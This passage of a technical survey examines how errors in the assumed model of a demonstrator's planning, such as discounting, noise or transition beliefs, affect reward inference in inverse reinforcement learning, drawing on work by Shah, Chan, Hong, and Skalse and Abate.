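The noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters provide better evidence that learning how the demonstrator plans helps. The known-rewards method gets 98.5 and 98.8 per cent for them, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption. Joint training gets only 75.8 and 77.0 per cent, so without known rewards the learner corrects for these biases no better than a standard noise model does.

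Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more overall, because they give the learner direct evidence about the planner. For the other ten demonstrators, joint training is slightly ahead, by 88.4 to 87.7 per cent. Shah and colleagues suggest that joint training benefits from starting with an optimal planner. Most of these demonstrators are near-optimal, and the known-rewards method does not start from an optimal planner.

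### The price of an approximate planner

To measure how much the network's inaccuracy lowered performance, Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact planner. Value iteration is not differentiable, so they used a smooth approximation to its maximum operation. When they inferred the optimal demonstrator's rewards with this planner, they obtained 98.1 per cent of the maximum possible reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the known-rewards method.

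The paper's text reports 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2, but this figure appears to come from the wrong column of the full results table. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as training the planner and the rewards together, and the table lists 88.5 per cent for that version. The 86.2 per cent belongs to a variant that alternates between training the two. Using the correct figure narrows the gap to the exact planner from about 12 points to about 10.

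The fairest comparison between the network and an exact planner is on the optimal demonstrator, when both learners correctly assume optimal planning. A network trained to plan optimally obtains 87.3 per cent there, 10.8 points less than the exact planner.

Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss in performance is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner. That is true for demonstrators without noise, where learning adds less than half a point to the score for assuming optimality. Over all twelve demonstrators, however, the known-rewards method scores 9.8 points higher than the better fixed assumption, which is about as much as the loss from using the network. The exact planner also does worse on average than either learning method, because it fails on several noisy demonstrators. On the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it scores 8.7 per cent, almost the same as the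 network that assumes optimality (8.5 per cent). It therefore probably fails because it assumes that the demonstrator makes no random mistakes, a problem that more accurate planning cannot fix.

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Ghosal and colleagues later tried a simple version of this, keeping the Boltzmann model and fitting only its noise parameter to human data. This improved reward learning even when people's errors were systematic.

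### Good predictions from useless rewards

Of the variants, joint training without the optimal starting point best predicted moves after the walls changed, but it recovered almost none of the reward. The next table compares its scores for the optimal demonstrator with those of other variants.

| Method | Actions predicted | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
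| Joint training without that start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Alternating training from an optimal start | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| Alternating training without that start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Exact planner assuming optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |

This is an empirical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The learner was trained only to predict behaviour and could fit both the planner and the rewards, so nothing in its training favoured the true rewards over others that allowed equally good predictions. A researcher who chose between the two joint versions by predictive accuracy would pick the one with the useless rewards.

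The two alternating versions predict the demonstrator's moves equally well, to within 0.2 points. Yet planning with one set of inferred rewards collects 86.2 per cent of the maximum, while planning with the other loses reward. A researcher could not have used prediction accuracy to decide which set to trust.

The theorem alone does not imply that this experiment would fail, because the theorem allows any planner, whereas the experiment used one network with a limited structure for thousands of grids. That restriction rules out a planner that simply stores a separate policy for each grid, but the result shows that it still leaves far too much freedom in the choice of planner.

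The learner does not seem to have found the sign flip either. Planning with negated rewards would lead to the worst squares and a large negative score. If some runs had found the true rewards and others their negatives, the average could still be near zero, but the scores would vary widely between runs, and the reported uncertainty is only 3.7 points. Shah explained to Filan that random rewards would produce a score near zero because the grids contain good and bad squares in a roughly symmetrical pattern.

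The inferred rewards must still carry some information about the true ones, since the predictions stay accurate when the walls move. The rewards may encode this information in a way that only the learned planner can decode. For example, the learner could mark a good square by giving unusual numbers to the squares around it, and the network's first layers could learn to detect that pattern. The rewards and the learned planner would then predict the demonstrator's moves well together, but an ordinary planner, which treats each number as the reward for its own square, would head for the wrong squares.

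The figure of 2.6 per cent may be unreliable, because the paper's table gives the same result, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators, which would be very unlikely if each had been measured separately. But the conclusion does not depend on that figure, since the alternating version without the optimal start also fails for every demonstrator, with scores from −8.7 to −0.8 per cent.

The exact planner predicts the demonstrator's moves only slightly better than guessing among the five actions, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. This is partly because several moves can be equally good. A network can learn which of them the demonstrator prefers, but a planner given only the rewards has no basis for choosing between them.

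Ties probably do not explain the whole gap. On an open grid, at most two moves bring the demonstrator closer to a given square, so guessing between them would still be right about half the time. The inferred rewards may also be wrong about the less valuable squares, which hardly affects the reward score. Either way, poor predictions do not prove that a method has incorrectly inferred what the demonstrator wants.

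### Has the cost fallen since 2019?

Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as differentiable planners did, and these planners have since improved a great deal. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in the original value iteration network (VIN). The VIN uses the same transition weights at every square, although a square next to a wall behaves differently from an open one. It also has too few layers to plan far ahead. Even in 15-by-15 mazes, it never reached the goal when the shortest path was longer than 30 steps.

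Their network computes separate transition weights for each square from the map and can have up to 5,000 layers. Very deep networks are hard to train, so the researchers also apply the loss directly to some of the intermediate layers that are deep enough for the length of the path. In 35-by-35 mazes with shortest paths of 100 to 200 steps, the new network succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time and the original VIN never succeeded. In 100-by-100 mazes with paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps, the new network succeeded 88.65 per cent of the time.

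This greater accuracy takes more computing power, and training requires knowing the length of each shortest path. Wang and colleagues trained their network to solve mazes, not to infer rewards from biased behaviour. A more accurate network should reduce the 10.8-point shortfall, but it might give joint training more ways to fit behaviour with the wrong rewards. The maze experiments do not test either possibility.

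Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this drawback by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The training examples are behaviour whose rewards are known. They reran Shah and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 policies for training, 2,000 for checking progress and 1,000 for the test. Over 30 runs, their method scored close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the known-rewards method on every one. They attribute this to two sources of error in the older method, which has to approximate the planner and then work backwards through that approximation.

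This approach can infer a goal even from behaviour that does not aim to reach it. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means that the object is at the target throughout, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored zero or less. In another test, the arm reached for the mirror image of the target, and the method still inferred the right goal almost perfectly. A learner that assumed near-optimal behaviour would have inferred that the mirror image was the goal.

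The theorem still applies, but the known rewards in the training data now supply the missing assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward function approaches the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour. If the training tasks contained a reward function and its negative equally often, and both led to the same behaviour, the method would return zero everywhere. The proof also requires demonstrators to behave the same way during training and use, much as Shah and colleagues assume a constant planner.

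The method also needs many labelled examples. In a task where the robot arm circled the mirror image of the target, the method scored 0.93 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but 0.50 with 80 tasks and 100 states per task. When the labelled states did not cover every situation the robot might explore, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could collect without doing the task.

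A learner with known rewards therefore no longer has to accept the drawbacks of an approximate planner. No comparable result exists for a learner without known rewards, a harder case that is closer to ordinary life. Recent work still tends to estimate the parts of a demonstrator separately. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then uses those beliefs to infer rewards. It lists inferring the two together as possible future work.

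## What a wrong or a right model of the bias does to inference

Shah and colleagues' network had to learn how its demonstrators planned. Chan and colleagues instead specified which planner the learner should assume, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and measured how well it then inferred the rewards.

### Biased agents in 20 random problems

They generated 20 of their small random MDPs, in which each action could lead to either of two randomly chosen states. For each type and strength of bias, they drew demonstrations of three lengths, up to 30 moves, with ten starting from every unrewarded state. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly to the 64 candidate reward functions, so approximation errors could not distort the results.

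When the learner assumed the correct planner, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the rewards better than it did from a rational agent, and the advantage grew with longer demonstrations. Chan and colleagues had expected it to learn most from rational demonstrators. At 30 moves, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist (ω = 3.16), followed by an agent that greatly underestimated its control over events (n = 0.1) and then a Boltzmann-rational agent (β = 10).

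Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, and the statistical test compared the rational agent with the best setting of each bias, so the results don't show that biased agents are usually more informative. Prospect bias probably doesn't help because the agent plans rationally for a distorted copy of the rewards, so its behaviour varies no more than a rational agent's would.

### How a mistake can be informative

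In the gym example, the later benefit of exercising is 10, 30 or 50. An agent that does not discount goes home if the benefit is 10 and exercises if it is 30 or 50, so an observer can't tell the two higher values apart. A naive discounter with k = 1 goes home if the benefit is 10, leaves a membership unused if it is 30 and exercises if it is 50, so an observer who knows how it plans can identify the benefit.

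Chan and colleagues measure this advantage by mutual information, the amount by which seeing a policy reduces uncertainty about the reward function:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the policy, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With three equally likely benefits and natural logarithms, H(R) is 1.10. Seeing the naive discounter's policy removes all of this uncertainty, while seeing the other agent's policy removes only 0.64. A learner with the correct planner has an average log loss of H(R | π), so no method can improve on the prior's average log loss by more than the mutual information.

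They prove that the difference between what an observer can learn about the reward from a biased agent and from a rational one can be as large as the observer's entire initial uncertainty. In one of their examples, the first of two actions has an unknown positive reward θ and the second has a reward of zero. A rational agent always takes the first action, so its policy is the same for every θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)). With β = 1, this probability is 73 per cent if θ = 1 and 88 per cent if θ = 2. Every value of θ gives a different probability, so the full policy identifies θ.

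An observer who sees only sampled choices may need a great many of them to infer θ. An agent with θ = 10 takes the wrong action about once in 22,000 choices, and one with θ = 11 about once in 60,000. The observer must also know β, because doubling β has the same effect on these choices as doubling θ.

### A short-sighted driver

Chan and colleagues also tested the idea in a driving simulator. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping close to a target speed. The learner has to infer how strongly the driver dislikes departing from that speed, from four possible values. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, makes the first move and plans again. The learner is given the exact number of steps.

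| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Ignoring the behaviour and treating all four values as equally likely would give a loss of 1.386, so the learner gains almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. That driver merges between the other cars however much it cares about speed. Drivers with shorter horizons also merge if they care little about speed, but leave the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough.

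The losses fit this description closely. A learner that could identify only which pair of values contained the true one would have a loss of 0.69. A learner that could distinguish one value from the other three, but couldn't tell those three apart, would have an average loss of 0.82. In both cases, the mistake is evidence of how much a driver values speed because only some drivers make it.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The driving example shows a drawback, since the informative drivers are the ones that leave the road.

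These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the experimenters gave the learner the planner. If the observer in the gym example didn't know the agent was a naive discounter, the unused membership would fit a benefit of 30 under one planner and 10 under another. Mutual information measures how much a policy reveals under a given planner, while the theorem concerns an observer who has no grounds for choosing a planner.

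### The cost of assuming ordinary noise

In another set of tests, the learner treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever its actual bias. This wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any difference between the biases did. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

In one grid, a small reward was close to the demonstrator and a larger one was farther away. The demonstrator planned at most four steps ahead, too few to reach the larger reward, so it went to the smaller one. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had considered both rewards, so it concluded that the nearer one could not be much smaller than the other.

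An observer who sees the unused gym membership and assumes the agent is a noisy non-discounter (β = 3) makes the same mistake. If the agent is a naive discounter with a benefit of 30, this observer gives the true value a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The log loss is 39, compared with 1.10 for an observer who ignored the behaviour.

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate an average. But the mistake can also lead to worse decisions. An assistant relying on the prior would expect an average benefit of 30 and help the person exercise, for a total reward of 13. One relying on the inference would keep the person at home, for a total reward of 0.

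Shah and colleagues found a milder effect when they scored the reward a plan collected, partly because their learner often only had to find the best square. How much a wrong model matters therefore depends on how much the learner must infer about the rewards.

### The right bias at the wrong strength

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume the correct type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption. It even did better when it assumed the wrong kind of myopia, with a low discount factor for an agent that had a short horizon, or the reverse.

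The gym example suggests why a rough model of the bias can be enough. Without noise, a naive discounter behaves differently for benefits of 10, 30 and 50 as long as k is between about 0.9 and 1.6, so an observer who assumes any value in that range will interpret the unused membership correctly. With noise (β = 3), an observer who assumes k = 0.8 would expect a person with a benefit of 30 to exercise. After seeing the unused membership, the observer would still give that benefit a probability of about 71 per cent, because the other explanations require a less likely mistake.

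These results are encouraging for anyone trying to model human biases, because nobody will measure a person's k exactly. But they come from a comparison with a poor alternative. Chan and colleagues note that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the bias.

### Small errors in behaviour, large errors in reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a model that predicts behaviour more accurately always leads to more accurate inferred rewards. Their learner is given the form of the reward function but not its parameters θ, such as the reward for reaching a goal. It chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most likely under its model of the demonstrator.

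The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in that model. It is the average, over the demonstrator's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen action's true probability to its probability under the model. It is zero when the demonstrator's true policy and the modeled policy are identical.

Their first result is that a model can describe a demonstrator almost perfectly and still lead the learner to badly wrong reward parameters. When actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, they can construct such a demonstrator for any model and any set of observed actions. The divergence between the model and the demonstrator can be as small as they like in every state and for every reward function, while the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

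In one example, an agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. Small numbers give more reward if θ is close to 0, and large numbers give more if θ is close to 1. The learner assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, sees it choose 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is close to 0, this agent is a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval next to 1. The true θ is therefore close to 0.

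The model still describes the agent's overall behaviour almost correctly, because the interval is so narrow. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the agent chooses a number inside it only about six times in 10,000. The learner is misled because its one observation happens to fall there.

Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's quirk falls exactly where the learner has data. The observed action is also unrepresentative. It has a higher probability density than any other action, but the agent almost always chooses something else.

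### A condition that limits the damage

To rule out such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. That is, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. So once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it cannot become more likely again.

Under this assumption, they bound the expected error:

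expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, at its true reward parameters. With plenty of data, the bound follows from comparing how well the estimate and the true θ fit the data under the learner's model. The learner chooses its estimate because it fits at least as well as the true θ. No policy can fit the data better on average than the demonstrator's own, so the estimate's advantage over the true θ is at most the KL divergence. The curvature also means that an estimate at distance d from the true θ must fit better by at least cd²/2. Therefore cd²/2 cannot exceed the divergence.

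The bound limits the squared error, so making the divergence a hundred times smaller lowers the limit on the error itself only tenfold. The bound also depends heavily on c. For the Boltzmann-rational agent with two actions and β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 10 if θ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and about 300 if the range extends to 5. At θ = 5 the agent hardly ever makes a mistake, so its behaviour barely changes with θ, and a small modelling error can shift the estimate a long way. Rational behaviour can reveal very little about rewards for the same reason.

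Natural behaviour can also violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so as θ rises, a sensible agent becomes less likely to move up and then more likely again.

They also bound the divergence that can result from two common mistakes, when the demonstrator has the wrong transition probabilities or the wrong discount factor. Each bound is proportional to the size of the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards of up to 4, the multiplier for errors in the transition probabilities is 100,000. An error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 1,000. That is too loose to be useful when the unknown reward is between 1 and 4, so evidence that small mistakes do little harm has to come from the experiments.

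### Misjudged slips and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues used three 8-by-4 grids, each with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava that trapped the agent with no reward. The agent had a 30 per cent chance of moving in a different direction from the one it chose. The demonstrator believed this chance was lower, so it was too willing to walk past lava to reach the goal. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, and it assumed that the demonstrator knew the true risk.

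The more the demonstrator underestimated the risk, the greater the error in the inferred value. But the error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and a small divergence led to a small error in all three grids. The results were similar when the demonstrator discounted the future too steeply and favoured the nearer stopping place.

They found the same pattern in a game where a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is. They simulated pilots that misjudged the strength of their engines and pilots that had not finished learning to fly. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate these players. As the learner's model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the learner's estimate of the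 pad's position steadily improved.

That is evidence that the result can hold for mistakes nobody designed. But the experimenters improved the model by mixing in a growing share of the policy it had to describe. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no such policy to mix in, and may correct one mistake while leaving or introducing another.

### Errors that look like different rewards

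In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask exactly which errors a given model can tolerate. They consider two standards for an acceptable answer. Under one, the inferred reward function must agree with the true one about which policies are optimal, and under the other, it must rank all policies in the same order.

If the learner assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, it is certain to find the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. This condition allows many kinds of noise but excludes most systematic errors. For example, a naive discounter with a gym membership and a benefit of 30 usually goes home, although exercising would bring more reward.

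A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner may be wrong about β. If it assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, it infers reward differences twice as large as the true ones, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors under either standard.

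These standards treat tiny and huge errors in the reward function the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to the same size, and compute a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

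Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a Boltzmann model tolerates a demonstrator's error exactly when, for every reward function under consideration, the demonstrator behaves as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with a slightly different reward function. The learner will then attribute the error to the rewards, but the resulting mistake will be small. They also work out how different the reward function may be. If the largest acceptable distance is 0.05, the change can be about 10 per cent of the size of the part of the reward function that affects the ranking of policies.

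The condition is exact but hard to apply, because a researcher would need to know how the demonstrator behaves under every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate therefore examine some common errors separately.

### When a tiny error has no safe size

One of these errors is a small inaccuracy in the observed policy. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 prefers one of two actions by 0.02 units of reward. It chooses that action 50.5 per cent of the time, and would choose it 49.5 per cent of the time if the preference were reversed. An error of one percentage point could therefore lead the learner to infer the opposite reward function, which is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards has this weakness.

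This result is little reason for concern about people with strong preferences, because it involves agents that are almost indifferent. Getting the preference backwards in this example makes a difference of only 0.02 units, but the distance measure ignores the scale of the rewards, so it doesn't show how small the error is.

Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors is harder to dismiss. However small the difference between the learner's discount factor and the demonstrator's, the learner can still infer a reward function far from the true one. In 2023 they had supposed that nearly correct discount factors would give nearly correct rankings, but a year later they proved that there is no such guarantee.

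The problem comes from potential shaping, a change to the rewards that leaves behaviour the same at one particular discount factor. Suppose a person can walk through corridor X or corridor Y, and gets a reward of 5 for entering Y. The person chooses Y. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 could infer the true rewards, but it could also add a reward of 950 for entering X and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With that discount factor the additions cancel, because

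950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0.

Both reward functions therefore explain the choice equally well. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.94, the additions make X worth 950 − 940 = 10. An assistant that plans with the added rewards and the correct discount factor will send the person through X, although the person prefers Y.

If the error in the discount factor is smaller, larger additions produce the same effect. For example, a reward of 95,000 and a penalty of 100,000 are enough if the true factor is 0.9499. The guarantee therefore fails for an error of any size. Continuing to plan with 0.95 does not help, because two people who discount at 0.94 can behave identically and still have reward functions that lead to different corridors when planning uses 0.95.

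A wrong transition rule causes a similar problem. Suppose the learner's model gives a move an 80 per cent chance of success, but the true chance is 70 per cent. A reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 40 for failure average zero under the learner's model, so the learner can't distinguish them from no rewards at all. Their true average is −5, and increasing both by the same factor can make the difference as large as we like.

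### What divides the two sets of results

Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities led to small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that such small errors can lead to very large errors in the reward. They can both be right, because reward errors that were small in the cases Hong and colleagues studied could still be very large in others.

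| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions the learner may infer | A family with a few unknown parameters | Any reward function |
| Best-fitting answer | Unique by assumption | Often one of many |
| Distance between rewards | Squared difference in the parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Type of guarantee | Average error over possible data | Limit on the error of every reward function that fits |

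The set of rewards the learner can choose from probably matters most. In the gridworlds, the learner had to infer only the value of the goal, so it could not infer a huge reward for entering one square and a huge penalty for leaving it. Chan and colleagues' learner was similarly restricted. Its 64 candidate reward functions gave rewards only for leaving three particular states, and no two of them differed by potential shaping. This restriction helps explain why the learner could do well with the wrong discount factor.

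Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if rewards depend only on the state and the action, the learner cannot offset a reward for success with a penalty for failure. But assuming that the demonstrator's true rewards are simple is not enough, because every true reward function has misleading alternatives that fit the same behaviour. The learner's restricted list of possible reward functions must exclude those alternatives and still contain the true one. Even then, they point out, a Boltzmann model with the wrong transition rule will recover the exact ranking only if the demonstrator's behaviour happens to match that model at some other value of β.

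A restricted list does not remove every danger either. Hong and colleagues' agent with the odd quirk had only one unknown parameter, and the learner still got it badly wrong. The bound also requires behaviour to change smoothly with the rewards. Skalse and Abate criticise this condition as opaque and say it may not hold in typical cases. They also object that a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to very bad inferences with no sign of error.

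The two approaches also differ in which errors they treat as large. The squared difference between two reward functions can be huge when one is a hundred times the other, even though the same policies are optimal under both. It can be tiny when opposite policies are optimal, if the rewards are all small numbers. Squared difference is a sensible measure for a single unknown, such as the position of a landing pad, but for an unrestricted reward function, the ranking of policies is a better guide to what an assistant would do.

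A researcher who wants to infer a few quantities in a well-understood task therefore has reason to expect better answers from a better model of the person. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments that fixed in advance what the person could value. If the learner also has to discover what the person could value, a nearly correct model of their planning guarantees very little about the accuracy of the inferred rewards.

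## What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Even if a learner is given the demonstrator's exact planner, including any bias, and a million observed actions from every state, it can't recover the whole reward function. The missing part usually makes no difference to an assistant working in the same environment if the demonstrator is unbiased, but it can reverse the assistant's advice if the demonstrator has a bias that the assistant tries to correct.

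### One missing number in each state

A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on the differences between the values of its actions. In a state with four actions, the four choice probabilities add up to one, so the learner has three independent numbers from which to infer four rewards. Rawat and Rust extend this count to all states and find a shortfall of one number per state.

Potential shaping, which produced the misleading rewards in the corridor example, exploits this gap. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for the end of an episode. The new reward function is

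R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the potential of each state as it enters and loses it as it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so the discount factor γ in the formula makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the current state is left over, and every action there loses the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping doesn't change the differences in value between actions or the choice probabilities. Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* for a planner that allows for its own noise, and credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the converse, that if two reward functions of this form give such a planner the same behaviour, they differ by potential shaping.

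In the gym example, take an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 and give the state of having a membership a potential of 10. Buying gains 9, so its reward rises from −1 to 8. Both later actions lose 10, so exercising falls from −16 to −26 and going home from 0 to −10. The original rewards describe someone who pays for a membership to get fit, while the new ones describe someone who enjoys signing up and hates to waste a membership. In both cases, buying is worth 8.9 at the start, and exercising then beats going home by 11. An assistant that also discounts at 0.9 would give both people the same advice.

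### Rewards copied from the behaviour

The log-probability estimator, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, is an extreme case of potential shaping:

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The estimator resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewards the agent for whatever it does. But here the learner has assumed a standard planner in advance, and the estimator still fits any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability.

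van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show why. A planner that allows for its own noise values a state at the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. If each Q is the logarithm of a probability, the sum is one and its logarithm is zero. Every state is then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to look ahead, and it chooses each action with exactly the observed probability. For a planner that ignores its own future noise, the same trick works after subtracting the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in each state.

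Rawat and Rust write the estimator in terms of the true reward function r and the value V of each state:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) − V(s)

This is potential shaping with V as the potential. The estimator credits each action with all its expected consequences as soon as the agent takes it. In the gym, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, it assigns almost exactly 0 to buying, to exercising and to the later benefit, −8.9 to going home at the start, and −11 to going home after buying.

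These numbers are very different from the true rewards, but they rank plans correctly. Under both reward functions, buying and exercising beats staying at home by 8.9, while buying and then going home is worse than staying at home by 1. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the estimator preserves such differences between policies as long as the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same.

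Suppose exercising at the gym no longer brings any benefit. The true reward for exercising is still −16, so the person should go home. The log-probability reward for exercising is still 11 higher than for going home, because it includes the benefit that has disappeared. An assistant using the log-probability reward would therefore send the person to exercise.

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because some reward function with the chosen anchor will fit any behaviour. An observer therefore can't tell from the data that the anchor is wrong, and a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions in a new environment. In the gym, going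 home is a natural anchor with a reward of zero. But once the person has exercised, the only action left is enjoying the benefit, so the observer would have to know in advance what fitness is worth to set the anchor there.

### Is the noise a mistake?

Even the noise in Boltzmann-rational choice has more than one interpretation. Economists usually assume that the agent chooses perfectly but has momentary tastes that the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers often assume that the agent values some randomness in its own choices. Kang proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. The literature on biased demonstrators generally uses a third interpretation, that the noise consists of errors.

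A learner could know the choice formula and β exactly and still not know whether an assistant should intervene, because the same choices can come from slips or from momentary tastes. Suppose a person chooses once between two actions worth 1 and 0, and picks the second with probability 0.27. If the person picks the second action by mistake, they get 0.73 on average, and an assistant that always picks the first action raises this to 1. If the choice reflects momentary tastes, the person already gets 1.31 on average, because they pick the second action only when they happen to want it more. The same assistant then lowers the average to 1.

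### Two rewards that only an unbiased planner can tell apart

The ambiguity is more serious when the agent discounts the future in a way that the assistant wants to correct. Suppose the agent can either stop and get 0 or continue. Continuing brings −1 now and 1 on the next step under one reward function, and −2 now and 3 on the next step under another.

If the agent gives the next step a weight of 1/2, as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 does, going on is worth

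−1 + ½ × 1 = −0.5 or −2 + ½ × 3 = −0.5.

The agent behaves identically under both reward functions, whatever its level of noise. An assistant that gives the next step a weight of 0.9 finds that going on is worth

−1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 or −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7.

It should advise stopping in the first case and continuing in the second. The learner can't tell from the agent's behaviour which case is real, even though it knows the discount function exactly.

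These numbers illustrate a general theorem by Skalse and Abate, who adapt potential shaping to naive agents, which wrongly expect to follow their present plan, and sophisticated agents, which foresee their later choices. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes a naive agent's value for every action by the same amount. Sophisticated potential shaping is the same condition on a sophisticated agent's values. They prove in Theorem 5 that such alternatives exist for every reward function and every choice of potentials if episodes have a limited length.

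The ordinary formula for changing rewards while preserving behaviour does not work for hyperbolic discounters. Suppose we lower the later benefit of exercise from 30 to 18. With k = 1, raising the reward for exercising from −16 to −10 leaves the choice after buying unchanged, since −10 + 18/2 is still −1. An exponential discounter would need no further change. But at the start, the hyperbolic weights on these two rewards are 1/2 and 1/3, so the full plan is now worth −1 − 5 + 6 = 0 instead of 1. The reward for buying must therefore rise from −1 to 0 to preserve a naive agent's behaviour. For a sophisticated agent it must stay at −1, because that agent never expected to exercise. In general, finding the right changes requires working backwards from the end of the episode.

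Skalse and Abate's Theorem 6 shows that the behaviour of a noisy sophisticated agent determines its reward function up to sophisticated potential shaping, and no further. Theorem 7 is the same result for a noisy naive agent. Skalse and Abate give no equally exact result for resolute agents, which keep to their original plan. A resolute agent's values depend on both time and state, but its reward function doesn't depend on time, so some potentials may have no matching reward function.

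### How general the problem is

Theorems 8 and 9 concern an observer who sees an agent's behaviour under one discount function and wants to know what the agent would do, or should do, under another. Both theorems apply to all three kinds of agent, at any level of noise.

Theorem 8 applies to any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to occur in an episode. For any such pair, there is an environment in which every reward function has an alternative that gives the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. If the agent doesn't discount exponentially, the alternative can also have a different optimal policy for an exponential discounter.

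Such environments are unlikely to be rare, because Theorem 9 extends the result to every "non-trivial" environment with episodes of limited length, as long as the two discount functions give the next step different weights. Skalse and Abate call a state controllable if the episode continues from it and if, in some state, the agent has two actions with different probabilities of leading to it. A transition rule is non-trivial if it has at least one controllable state. This covers nearly any environment in which choices have consequences, but excludes, for example, a fixed sequence of rooms where the agent's choices never affect which room comes next.

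The two theorems complement each other. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 both give the next step a weight of 1/2, so Theorem 9 doesn't apply. But they weight the step after that differently, at 1/3 and 1/4, so by Theorem 8 the problem still arises in some environment.

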